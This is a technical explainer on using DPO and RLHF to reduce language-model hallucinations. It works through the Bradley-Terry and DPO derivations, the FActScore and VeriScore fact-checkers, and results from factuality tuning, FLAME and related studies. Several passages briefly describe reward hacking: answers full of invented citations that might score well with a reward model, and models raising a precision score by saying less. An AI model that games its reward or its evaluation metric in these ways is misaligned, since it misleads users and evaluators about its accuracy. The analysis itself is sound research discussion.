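# DPO and RLHF for factual accuracy: data needs, annotation quality and the loss of valid answers

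## How DPO and RLHF learn which answer is more accurate

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) train a language model on comparisons between answers. Someone marks one of two answers to the same question as better, and training then makes answers like the better one more probable. Developers have mostly used these methods to make chatbots helpful and polite, but they can also mark the more accurate answer as better to target hallucinations, the fluent false statements that language models produce.

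RLHF is older than DPO. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which replaces most of the RLHF procedure with a single loss function.

Training a model to imitate correct text can favour a less accurate model over a more accurate one. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that almost always writes "idk, probably Paris?" is nearly always right, yet imitation training penalises it heavily if the training text contains any other reply. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many cities, including wrong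 ones, gets a better imitation score. Ranking answers by accuracy avoids this problem, as long as the ranking is sound.

### What a preference pair records

Asked the same question, "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?", a model might give two answers, "Paris", which is true, and "Beijing", which is false. A labeller picks "Paris". The training data records this choice only as a preference pair, which consists of the prompt x, the chosen answer y_w (w for "winning") and the rejected answer y_l (l for "losing"). The pair doesn't include whether either answer is true or why the labeller chose "Paris".

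A plain preference pair doesn't show whether both answers were true, both were false, or only one was true. Suppose the correct answer is "Paris". If the model offers "Beijing" and "Atlantis", a sensible labeller will choose "Beijing", and training will promote one falsehood over another. If it offers "Paris" and "Paris, France", one of two true answers will be marked as rejected. Nothing in the pair protects a valid alternative, meaning a correct answer other than the chosen one. Tian and colleagues, who rank answers by an automatic score, discard pairs with equal scores, but this helps only when the scores tie exactly.

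Both methods connect such pairs to a numerical score through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x,y), and that the probability of a labeller preferring one answer depends only on the difference between two rewards:

p(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

When two answers have the same score, the labeller is equally likely to pick either. When the scores differ by 1, the labeller picks the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and when they differ by 3, 95% of the time.

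Because only the difference between two answers' rewards matters, the preference labels don't determine the reward's absolute level. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions imply identical preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. A reward model could therefore score two false answers to one question at +4 and +3, and two true answers to another question at −1 and −2, without contradicting any label. From pairs alone, it can learn which of two answers is better, but it can learn to distinguish true from false only through the way people chose the pairs.

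### RLHF in three steps

InstructGPT is the standard example of RLHF. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Later training starts from the resulting model and must not move too far from a frozen copy of it, called the reference model.

In the second step the contractors ranked answers that the models had produced, on about 33,000 prompts. They ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which is an efficient use of their hours, because a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues fitted a reward model to these pairs. It is itself a language model, of 6 billion parameters, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. For each pair the training minimises

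−log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) )

which is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability that the labeller would choose as he did. Shuffling all the pairs into one big dataset made the reward model overfit after a single pass, since the pairs from one ranking overlap so heavily. The researchers cured this by keeping all pairs from a prompt together in one training step. They also shifted the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. A score of zero thus means "about as good as a typical demonstration", and tells a reader nothing about how much of the answer is true.

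The third step uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model writes an answer to one of about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No one labels answers at this stage. The researchers subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the language model becomes less like the reference model, because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was fitted on. A very different answer, such as one full of invented citations, might score very well.

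This training concerns truth less than one might assume, because the labelling instructions put helpfulness first. The researchers asked for truthfulness and harmlessness to come first only in the final evaluation. Any two contractors agreed on the better answer 72.6% of the time. InstructGPT still made up information less often than GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising a given text (21% against 41%). But InstructGPT had been through the whole pipeline and GPT-3 had no fine-tuning of this kind, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reward model contributed.

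### The objective and its optimum

Written out, PPO tries to find the model π that maximises

E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability of giving that answer. E[ ] is the average over prompts and the model's own answers. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over those answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets how strongly the model is penalized for diverging from the reference model.

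This problem has an exact solution. Divide the objective by −β, and it turns into the divergence between π and a reweighted version of the reference model, plus a term that π cannot influence. A divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two arguments coincide. So the best possible model is the reweighted reference model itself:

π∗(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that rises exponentially with the answer's reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one.

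Suppose "Paris" has reward 1, every other answer has reward 0, and β is 0.5. Then "Paris" gains a factor of e², or about 7.4.

| Answer | Reference model | Reward | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.30 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Beijing | 0.60 | 0 | 0.21 |
| All others | 0.10 | 0 | 0.03 |

At β = 5 the probability of "Paris" would rise only to 0.34, and at β = 0.1 it would exceed 0.999. "Beijing" is still six times as likely as the remaining answers combined, because answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds. Two equally good true answers should also keep theirs, if the reward treats them as equal.

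### From the optimum to the DPO loss

The formula looks as if it made reinforcement learning unnecessary, but nobody can use it directly. Computing Z(x) means summing over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by reading the formula backwards. Take logarithms, solve for the reward, and the result is

r(x,y) = β · log( π∗(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

An answer's reward is thus a matter of how much more likely the optimal model makes it than the reference model did, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. Now put this into the Bradley-Terry formula, which contains only the difference between two rewards. The awkward term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and drops out. What remains is the probability of a preference in terms of two language models, with no reward model anywhere. Replace the unknown optimum with the model in training,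 π_θ (θ stands for its adjustable parameters), and ask for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. For one pair the loss is

L = −log σ( β·log[ π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β·log[ π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

and the DPO loss is the average of this over all pairs. It has the same shape as the reward-model loss above. The only change is that the log-ratios now stand in for the reward, which is why the paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model". Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on RLHF, fits the whole calculation into four lines of code.

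Take the pair "Paris" over "Beijing", again with β = 0.5. When training begins, the model and the reference model are the same, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69. Suppose that after some steps the probability of "Paris" has risen from 0.30 to 0.45 and that of "Beijing" has fallen from 0.60 to 0.40. The log-ratio is log 1.5 = 0.405 for "Paris" and log 0.667 = −0.405 for "Beijing". Their difference is 0.81, which multiplied by β gives 0.405. Since σ(0.405) = 0.60, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to −log 0.60 = 0.51.

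Halving both of the later probabilities, to 0.225 for "Paris" and 0.20 for "Beijing", also halves both ratios. The difference between their logarithms doesn't change, so the loss is still 0.51. But "Paris" is now less likely than before training, and more than half of the probability has gone to answers that the pair does not mention. Like the pair, the loss ranks the two answers without setting how probable either should be. This can also happen in real training. Lambert points to a DPO run on the small Olmo 1B model in which the chosen answers' probability can drift down while the margin over the rejected ones widens.

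### When the two methods share an optimum

In theory, RLHF and DPO solve the same problem, so any difference in factual accuracy between them needs an explanation. The derivation of this equivalence assumes conditions that real training only partly meets.

First, preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference methods, lists the usual violations, which are that people's preferences can be circular and that different labellers want different things. One rater of biographies may care most about correct dates while another dislikes padding, and no single reward reproduces both. Labels from an automatic fact-checker fit the model poorly for another reason, which is that Bradley-Terry assumes a labeller sometimes picks the worse answer. If labellers chose "Paris" 73 times in 100, the DPO loss would be lowest at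 a reward gap of about 1, and the model would settle at the optimum in the table. If they chose it every time, as a checker with fixed verdicts would, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, and no finite gap would minimise it. Raheja and Pochhi describe this as a tendency of DPO to overfit when preferences are deterministic. Such labels also push a separate reward model's scores apart, but PPO then applies the penalty for drift to every answer it samples. DPO has no such penalty on sampled answers, so although its constraint holds at the optimum, the model can drift during training.

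The proof also assumes that the model can represent any probability distribution. A real network shares its parameters across prompts, so raising the probability of "Paris" for one question also changes the probabilities of answers to other questions. The reference model must give every relevant answer some probability, because the log-ratio is undefined when that probability is zero and unreliable when it is tiny. DPO and RLHF must also use the same β and the same reference model. Finally, training must reach the optimum, which nobody can verify in practice.

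The last condition concerns the data, where the two methods differ most in practice. DPO in its basic form is offline, so the model learns only from answers collected before training starts. PPO is online, because it scores answers sampled from the model as it changes. Raheja and Pochhi cite a theorem that offline methods such as DPO need data covering every answer the model might come to produce, whereas online methods need to cover only the answers the best model would produce. If training pushes a model towards a new kind of false claim, an offline dataset may contain no pair that penalises it.

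The use of fresh answers only partly separates RLHF from DPO. Most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT came from answers by the supervised models, with only some from the PPO models. In the third step, the model generated new answers, but the reward model scored them by extrapolating from largely older judgements. Developers can also use fresh answers with DPO by sampling them from a DPO-trained model, labelling them and training again.

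DPO is much simpler to run than RLHF because it needs no separate reward model and samples nothing during training. Rafailov and colleagues report that it also did slightly better. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for RLHF with PPO at its best setting. These win rates measure general quality, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, and are weak evidence of which method produces fewer false claims.

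### How a fact-checker scores a long answer

A short answer such as "Paris" is either right or wrong, but a three-paragraph biography usually mixes correct and incorrect claims. Checking a biography by hand is slow, and Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid about $4 for each short one in *FActScore*. Many experiments on accuracy therefore use an automatic fact-checker to choose the better of two long answers.

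FActScore, the scorer from that paper, works in two stages. A language model first splits the answer into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each. For each statement the system then retrieves passages from Wikipedia, and a second language model judges whether they support it. The score of the answer is its factual precision:

factual precision = supported claims / all claims

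Suppose a model writes, "Yo-Yo Ma, born in Paris in 1951, is a cellist. He studied at Juilliard and at Harvard." The five claims are that he was born in Paris, was born in 1951, is a cellist, studied at Juilliard, and studied at Harvard. The source supports all but the year, which should be 1955. Factual precision is therefore 4/5, or 80%, and the hallucination rate is the remaining 20%. FActScore gives every claim equal weight, so the wrong year lowers the score as much as a wrong instrument would. It also assumes that whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate and that the source does not contradict itself, which is why Min and colleagues used only biographies and Wikipedia.

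A second answer, "Yo-Yo Ma is a cellist", makes one claim, which is supported, so its precision is 100%. A preference pair built on FActScore would mark this answer as chosen and the fuller answer as rejected, even though the fuller answer contains four correct facts. Min and colleagues acknowledge that FActScore does not penalise a model for saying little and leaves out prompts the model declines to answer, so they advise reporting the abstention rate and the number of facts alongside it. In their test, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4's biographies contained 61 facts on average and ChatGPT's 37.

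Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, changed both stages and the final sum. Their checker extracts only claims that evidence could settle. If the answer had added that Ma's tone is "like warm honey", FActScore might well have counted a sixth, unsupported claim and dropped to 67%, whereas VeriScore would skip it. The evidence comes from Google Search instead of Wikipedia. And the score combines precision P with a measure of recall, R = min(S/K, 1), where S is the number of supported claims and K the number that a full answer should contain:

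F1@K = 2·P·R / (P + R)

With K = 10, the five-claim answer has P = 0.8 and R = 0.4, for a score of 0.53. The stub has P = 1 and R = 0.1, for a score of 0.18. The five-claim answer now ranks above the stub, although no fact in either has changed.

The choice of score determines what training rewards, and even two versions of the same score can give different results. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims the compared models make in a given domain. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5 as the judging model, describes K as the median number of supported claims. Either way, K depends on which models are compared, so F1 values from different papers are not directly comparable.

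VeriScore counts a claim as "unsupported" whether the search results contradict it or are inconclusive, so a true but obscure fact can count against an answer just as a false one does. When three people judged 320 claims against the search results, they found 55% supported and 2.8% contradicted. The evidence was inconclusive for the remaining 42%.

### Three things that go by the name of RLHF

Papers on accuracy often report that DPO did better or worse than "RLHF". The label covers three different opponents.

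The first is PPO on a reward model fitted to preference pairs. If DPO and PPO start from the same model and learn from the same pairs, the comparison tests the algorithms. The pairs may come from people, as for InstructGPT, or from an automatic judge.

Researchers often compare DPO with a finished chat model that its developer trained with RLHF. Tian and colleagues use Llama-2-chat, Meta's chat model, as their example of "standard" RLHF with human preference labels, and compare it with DPO on pairs that an automatic score had ordered by accuracy. The two models differ not only in algorithm but also in their prompts, the source of their labels and the quality those labels measure. If DPO does better, it is probably because training on accuracy labels improves accuracy. The comparison doesn't show whether PPO would have done as well with the same labels.

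The third kind of comparison sets DPO against online reinforcement learning that uses a fact-checker's scores as the reward. The model writes answers, the checker scores each one, and an algorithm such as PPO or GRPO (group relative policy optimisation, which compares each answer's score with the average of its group) makes the better ones more likely. Unlike the methods DPO faces in the first two comparisons, which can use human labels, this one uses no human preferences, so "human feedback" is a misnomer. A preference pair would record the same order for scores of 0.8 and 0.2 as for 0.8 and 0.79, but the scores themselves also show the size of the gap. The same checker can order the pairs for DPO and score the fresh answers for reinforcement learning, which holds the judge constant across the two methods.

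## Stanford's factuality tuning: DPO on automatically labelled pairs against an RLHF chat model

Tian and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, introduced the use of DPO for factual accuracy in a November 2023 preprint on what they call factuality tuning. A language model writes several answers to each question, an automatic procedure scores them for accuracy without human labels, and DPO trains a model to prefer the higher-scoring ones. Researchers still use this method, and *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) applies it to summaries.

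The preprint reports different figures from the version published in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The researchers changed the data and enlarged the test sets between the two versions. Most of the findings still held in the published version, but one nearly disappeared.

### Two ways to score an answer

The first labelling method is FActScore. In this version, GPT-3.5 extracts the claims from each answer, and a small Llama model fine-tuned for fact-checking checks them. The answer with the higher factual precision becomes the chosen answer in the pair. The method works only where a good article exists, so Tian and colleagues limited their topics to people and medical conditions with Wikipedia pages.

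The second method scores a text by how consistently a model answers questions about its claims, so it needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 again extracts the claims, then rewrites each as a question. Llama-1-7B, an early open model from Meta, answers every question 20 times, and a program groups the answers that mean the same. The share of answers in the largest group is the claim's score, and the average over all claims is the text's score. If 14 of 20 answers to "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?" are 1955 and six are 1953, the claim gets 0.7. The method assumes that a model that keeps giving the same answer is usually right.

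The wording of the questions matters. The model might answer "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" with "cello" half the time and "basketball" the other half, which would make it look unsure about his instrument. Asking "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" avoids this.

The self-agreement score doesn't depend on whether the 20 answers match the claim. Suppose two biographies differ only in the birth year (1955 in one, 1951 in the other). Both lead to the same question, so both get about 0.7, and the label favours the true one only by luck. The score favours biographies that keep to subjects on which the model answers consistently. Tian and colleagues describe this as the aim in the 2024 version, where they add a variant called expected confidence. This variant sums the squared shares of all the groups (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 in the example), so it doesn't depend on what the biography claimed either.

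A model can be consistently wrong. Min and colleagues tested a related method, which checks a claim against other texts by the same model. It reached an F1 score of 66 out of 100 at spotting unsupported claims in biographies written by InstructGPT, while the same checking model reached 79 when given Wikipedia passages.

Self-agreement also works badly when a question has several right answers. In another of Min and colleagues' tests, a program turned the claim that Samuel Oboh is an architect into the question "What is Samuel Oboh's job?", and the answer was "Vice President", which is also correct. If a model gave each answer ten times out of 20, the true claim that he is an architect would score only 0.5. Such labels penalize facts that have valid alternatives, even before DPO begins.

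### From 296 people to 13,320 pairs

For the preprint, Llama-1-7B wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. Ten answers form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, which gives

296 × 45 = 13,320 pairs

at most, since Tian and colleagues discard ties. The medical set covers 150 conditions, with six questions about each and six answers to each question. Six answers form 15 pairs, so the maximum is

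150 × 6 × 15 = 13,500 pairs.

The 2024 version trains on 288 people, or at most 12,960 biography pairs.

These totals overstate the size of the datasets because the pairs reuse the same answers. The 13,320 biography pairs come from only 2,960 scored biographies, and the 13,500 medical pairs come from 5,400 answers. Each biography appears in nine pairs, so if the checker badly overrates one, it can put several pairs in the wrong order.

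Tian and colleagues cite the FActScore work, in which a professional needed about 9 minutes to check one biography and checking 505 of them cost about $2,000. At those rates, human labelling of the 2,960 training biographies would take 444 hours and cost about $11,700. The medical answers would add 810 hours and about $21,400 if each took as long to check. A large company could easily pay this, but it would have to pay again whenever it wanted labels for a new model's answers.

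Human checkers would also have disagreed on some claims. Min and colleagues hired freelancers with fact-checking experience at $15 to $25 an hour and gave them a two-hour qualification test. Two freelancers checking the same claim agreed 88% to 96% of the time, depending on which model had written the biography.

In Tian and colleagues' experiment, about 13,000 overlapping pairs were enough for a large gain on a narrow task. They trained on only one amount of data per task, so the experiment doesn't show whether 3,000 pairs would have done as well, or whether adding biographies of new people would help more than adding biographies of the same people.

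### Results on Llama-2-7B

Supervised fine-tuning first trained the model to imitate all the sampled answers, including the bad ones, and DPO then trained it to prefer the more accurate ones. The RLHF baseline was the Llama-2-chat model of the same size. FActScore counted correct and incorrect claims in answers about people and medical conditions absent from the training set. On the medical questions, a correct claim counted only if it was also relevant.

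The preprint gives these averages per answer:

| Llama-2-7B model | Biographies: correct / incorrect claims | Precision | Medical: correct / incorrect claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.19 / 5.19 | 0.701 | 11.75 / 6.75 | 0.635 |
| RLHF chat model | 19.03 / 6.41 | 0.748 | 9.63 / 5.50 | 0.636 |
| DPO, Wikipedia labels | 17.06 / 2.00 | 0.895 | 12.53 / 3.47 | 0.783 |
| DPO, self-agreement labels | 11.31 / 2.06 | 0.846 | 11.41 / 4.80 | 0.704 |

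With Wikipedia labels, the hallucination rate was 58% lower than the chat model's on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. The biographies had about four fewer false claims each, but also about two fewer true ones. The medical answers had fewer false claims and more true ones.

The model trained on self-agreement labels did less well than its precision suggests. Its biographies contained about as many false claims as those of the model trained on Wikipedia labels, but 41% fewer correct claims than the chat model's. Labels that favour safe subjects encourage a model to raise its precision by saying less.

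The result for Wikipedia labels held in the 2024 version, which tested biographies of 125 people instead of 59. Precision on biographies was 0.880, against 0.774 for the chat model and 0.687 for SFT. But with self-agreement labels, Tian and colleagues found a precision of 0.783, or 0.797 with the expected-confidence variant. The lead over the chat model shrank from ten points to one or two, and the self-agreement biographies contained about 12 correct claims each, compared with 21 for the chat model. On medical questions, the self-agreement models kept a lead of about nine points.

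FActScore both labelled the training pairs and graded the results, so a model could have learned to score well without becoming more accurate. Tian and colleagues therefore hired people through Prolific, a recruitment site for studies, gave them the title of the right Wikipedia article and asked them to count the facts and errors. This check covered models built on Llama-1, with 25 answers per model.

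| Task | Judge | SFT | DPO, Wikipedia labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | People | 0.582 | 0.846 |
| Biographies | FActScore | 0.669 | 0.921 |
| Medical | People | 0.662 | 0.838 |
| Medical | FActScore | 0.534 | 0.806 |

Human raters measured nearly the same gain on biographies as FActScore did. On medical questions they measured a gain of 18 points, compared with 27 by FActScore, which may therefore have overstated the improvement, though 25 answers are too few to be sure. The raters relied on Wikipedia, as FActScore did, so they would have missed any error that came from it. They also never saw the chat model's answers, so the claim that factuality tuning beats RLHF rests on automatic scoring alone.

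### Does this show that DPO beats RLHF?

Tian and colleagues write that fine-tuning for factuality "outperforms conventional RLHF". This is true of the two finished models, but it doesn't follow that one training method outperforms the other.

The two models differed in their labels as well as their algorithms. General human preferences are a doubtful guide to accuracy because, as *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) points out, annotators often prefer fluent or confident answers even when they are wrong. The DPO model had also been trained on the same kind of question as the test, while the chat model had been trained for general conversation. Tian and colleagues didn't try PPO on their own labels, and only later experiments used the same fact-checker for both methods.

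The paper's other comparisons are more informative. The SFT and DPO models share a base model and a set of sampled answers, but only the DPO model was trained on which answers were more accurate, so the rise from 0.701 to 0.895 on biographies is good evidence that DPO on accuracy labels works. Tian and colleagues also tested inference-time intervention, which uses FActScore labels to find a direction in the model's internal activations and shifts them that way as the model writes. It reached 0.760 on biographies and 0.730 on medical questions. DPO scored higher on both tasks with the same kind of label, but neither comparison tests DPO against RLHF.

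The researchers also applied DPO on top of the RLHF chat model. In the preprint, training with Wikipedia labels raised precision on biographies from 0.748 to 0.831. False claims fell from 6.41 to 4.06 per biography, and correct claims rose slightly, from 19.03 to 19.94. The 2024 version shows a smaller gain in precision, from 0.774 to 0.821, and a slight drop in correct claims. On medical questions, the preprint reports a rise in precision from 0.636 to 0.682, but the claim counts printed beside 0.682 (9.38 correct and 5.25 incorrect) give a precision of 0.641. The 2024 version reports a rise from 0.619 to 0.667.

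Training on accuracy labels improved a model that had already been through RLHF, so DPO can be used after RLHF as well as instead of it. Some of the gain on biographies was possible without any training. DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of different layers of the network as it generates text, raised the chat model's precision on biographies to 0.802 in the preprint, but it lowered precision on medical questions.

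Oddly, the chat model ended at 0.831, while the plain model reached 0.895. This may be partly because the pairs consist of answers by Llama-1. A chat model probably writes quite differently, so the pairs may not cover its errors. Tian and colleagues don't test this explanation.

The 2024 version gives some idea of how much training on the test subject matters. When Tian and colleagues trained the chat model on medical pairs and tested it on biographies, precision rose from 0.774 to 0.796, compared with 0.821 after training on biography pairs. When they trained it on biography pairs and tested it on medical questions, precision rose from 0.619 to 0.635, compared with 0.667 after training on medical pairs. Between a third and a half of the gain carried over to the other subject. The rest depended on training and testing on the same kind of question, an advantage the original chat model didn't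 have.

The high scores also don't carry over to obscure people. In *EVER*, Kang, Ni and Yao (2023) re-ran the method with Wikipedia labels on Llama-2-7B-chat and tested it on the 183 people from the FActScore work, some of them very little known. Precision rose from 36.8% to 45.4%, a gain of about as many points as in the original experiment, but more than half of the claims were still unsupported. (Yao is an author of both papers, so this isn't a fully independent replication.) Min and colleagues had already found that ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became rarer. Ranking a model's own answers is of limited use here, because no pair can favour the right birthplace if none of ten sampled biographies contains it.

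### Why a crude string match made better labels

To compute self-agreement, a program has to decide which answers mean the same thing. In the preprint, Tian and colleagues tried two ways of doing this, with 12 answers per question instead of 20. One was a string match, which treats two answers as equal only if they contain the same words, apart from function words such as "the". The other was to ask GPT-3.5. The string match led to a precision of 0.840 on biographies, against 0.794 with GPT-3.5, even though it would separate "the US" from "America" and GPT-3.5 should group them together. On medical questions the two were nearly level, at 0.673 and 0.668. The string match also did better on both tasks when the researchers scored claims by entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread over the groups.

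Their suggested explanation relies on the fact that a preference pair records only which response ranks higher. Suppose the true self-agreement is 0.80 for one biography and 0.70 for another. A string match that misses paraphrases might lower both by 0.20, to 0.60 and 0.50, and the first would still rank higher. GPT-3.5 might score the first 0.08 too low and the second 0.08 too high. Its scores of 0.72 and 0.78 are closer to the truth but reverse the order.

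According to the preprint, string matching consistently underestimates entropy. This looks like a slip, since splitting paraphrases into separate groups should raise it. The argument works either way as long as the error always has the same sign and about the same size, but that is doubtful. There are more ways to phrase a reason for someone's fame than a birth year, so string matching will penalize some biographies more than others. Tian and colleagues didn't count how many pairs each method put in the wrong order, and the 2024 version drops the comparison with GPT-3.5. I would treat the result only as a useful warning that a more accurate scorer doesn't necessarily produce better pairs.

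### A plainer style

Factuality tuning also made the models' sentences simpler and more direct, with fewer casual phrases. GPT-4 judged the model trained on Wikipedia labels less conversational than the SFT model in 77.5% of 40 Llama-1 samples and 65.6% of 32 Llama-2 samples.

The labels probably caused this unintentionally. A storytelling sentence earns no credit under FActScore, and it may add a claim that Wikipedia can't confirm. If the livelier of two biographies tends to be labelled the worse one, DPO will train the model to avoid lively writing as well as factual errors.

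In the 2024 version, GPT-4 also compared the models' fluency on 100 samples. Compared with the SFT model, it rated the model trained on Wikipedia labels as better only 33% of the time, and the two models trained on self-agreement labels as better 75% and 80% of the time. The labels that were best for accuracy therefore produced the least fluent of the three DPO models. These ratings cover only style. The FLAME experiments later measured how accuracy-only DPO affects general helpfulness.

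A plain style can make an answer look more reliable than it is. In a sample biography of the film-maker Greta Gerwig, the model trained on Wikipedia labels generated the claim that she was nominated for the Best Actress Oscar for her performance in *Lady Bird*, a film she directed but did not appear in.

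## The FLAME experiments: where the preferred answers come from

Tian and colleagues built every preference pair from answers that a language model had written unaided. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that more accurate preferred answers, such as ones written with the help of Wikipedia, can make a model much less accurate. The researchers, from the University of Waterloo, Carnegie Mellon University and Meta, then applied this finding to a general assistant with 70 billion parameters.

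### More accurate answers, a less accurate model

The pilot experiment used Llama-2-7B and one task, writing biographies. The base model wrote ten biographies of each of 495 people, with five examples in its prompt to show the format. It then wrote ten more per person with ten Wikipedia passages added to the prompt, a technique called retrieval augmentation. The passages raised its FActScore (factual precision, in per cent) from 39.1 to 55.4 on the 183 test people from the FActScore work.

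Lin and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on the unaided biographies and another on the retrieval-assisted ones, then ran DPO on each. The first DPO run used FActScore to rank the unaided biographies of each person, much as Tian and colleagues had done. In the second, the retrieval-assisted biography was always the chosen answer and an unaided one was the rejected answer. None of the trained models had access to Wikipedia during the test.

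| Llama-2-7B model | FActScore | Correct / false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, unaided | 39.1 | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| Base model with Wikipedia passages | 55.4 | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| SFT on unaided answers | 37.9 | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| SFT on retrieval-assisted answers | 35.7 | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO, unaided answers ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO, retrieval-assisted preferred to unaided | 23.5 | 12.7 / 34.9 |

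The model scored about two points lower when trained to imitate the better biographies than when trained to imitate its own. Training it with DPO to prefer the better biographies lowered the score by another 12 points. The second DPO model made 11 more false claims per biography than the SFT model before it, while correct claims fell by less than one per biography, so most of the drop came from added false claims.

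The two DPO runs differ in more than the source of the chosen answers. In the first run, Lin and colleagues used FActScore to check the order of each pair. In the second, they ordered the pairs by source alone, so some chosen biographies were probably less accurate than the rejected ones. DPO can also train a model to favor any feature that separates chosen from rejected answers. Biographies written from Wikipedia passages probably contain more exact dates and titles, and a model can copy that style without having the facts. Ranking retrieval-assisted biographies against each other would have helped separate the effects of unfamiliar facts and style, but Lin and colleagues didn't try this.

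### Why unfamiliar facts might do harm

Lin and colleagues attribute this result to facts in the retrieval-assisted answers that the model can't produce by itself. Suppose a Wikipedia passage names the teacher of an obscure cellist. Training makes that name more probable, but the model has stored almost nothing about the cellist that would lead to it. Instead, the model can learn a general habit of naming a teacher in a cellist's biography, so it makes up a name when it writes about another obscure cellist without a passage to draw on.

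Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea with SFT on short factual questions. They put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S many times and classed the fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then trained the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, so the harm came late. When the researchers stopped training at the best point on a separate set of questions, after 5 to 10 passes over the data, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference. After 50 passes the harm was severe. A model trained only on unknown facts could still answer 95.6% of the easiest test questions at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% at the end. Across the runs, a straight line described test accuracy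 (in per cent) fairly well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known facts learned / all examples) − 8.3 · (unknown facts learned / all examples)

Learning an unknown fact thus lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known one raised it. Accuracy also fell on types of question absent from the training data, which Gekhman and colleagues take as a sign that the model had learned to give answers not based on its stored knowledge. In another experiment that supports this reading, they replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered only 56% to 59% of the questions, but its accuracy on those stayed at 61.8% however long they trained it. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) similarly reports that a model's wrong answers tend to resemble the responses attached to unfamiliar training examples.

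A more recent experiment points to a different cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model, which countries thousands of invented places belonged to. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. The model knew nothing about either set, so training on either should have been equally likely to teach it to answer without a basis. Yet after training on 10,000 places, accuracy on facts the model had previously got right fell by 10.3 points with the name-like places and by 2.1 with the codes. With a million places, it fell by 39 points with the names and by at most 4 with the codes. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names.

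Interference alone doesn't explain the FLAME pilot very well. It should mainly reduce the number of correct claims, but the DPO model lost few of those and added many false ones, which looks more like a tendency to assert too much. However, many of the 183 people in the test set are obscure, so the model had few correct facts about them to lose, and the claim counts aren't enough to decide between the two explanations.

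### Does the effect hold for long answers?

The experiments on short questions leave open whether unfamiliar facts do the same harm in biographies. A team including researchers from the University of Washington and Stanford tested this in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), again with SFT. They trained three chat models on either Wikipedia text or the models' own answers, after removing some of the claims with one of two filters. The first kept the claims that Wikipedia supported. The second used a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. They kept the number of claims per training text equal so that differences in length couldn't explain the results.

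For biographies by Mistral-7B-Instruct, precision was as follows:

| Training text | Factual precision |
|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% |
| Wikipedia text, filtered by the probe | 66.9% |
| Own answers, filtered by Wikipedia | 69.5% |
| Own answers, filtered by the probe | 76.6% |

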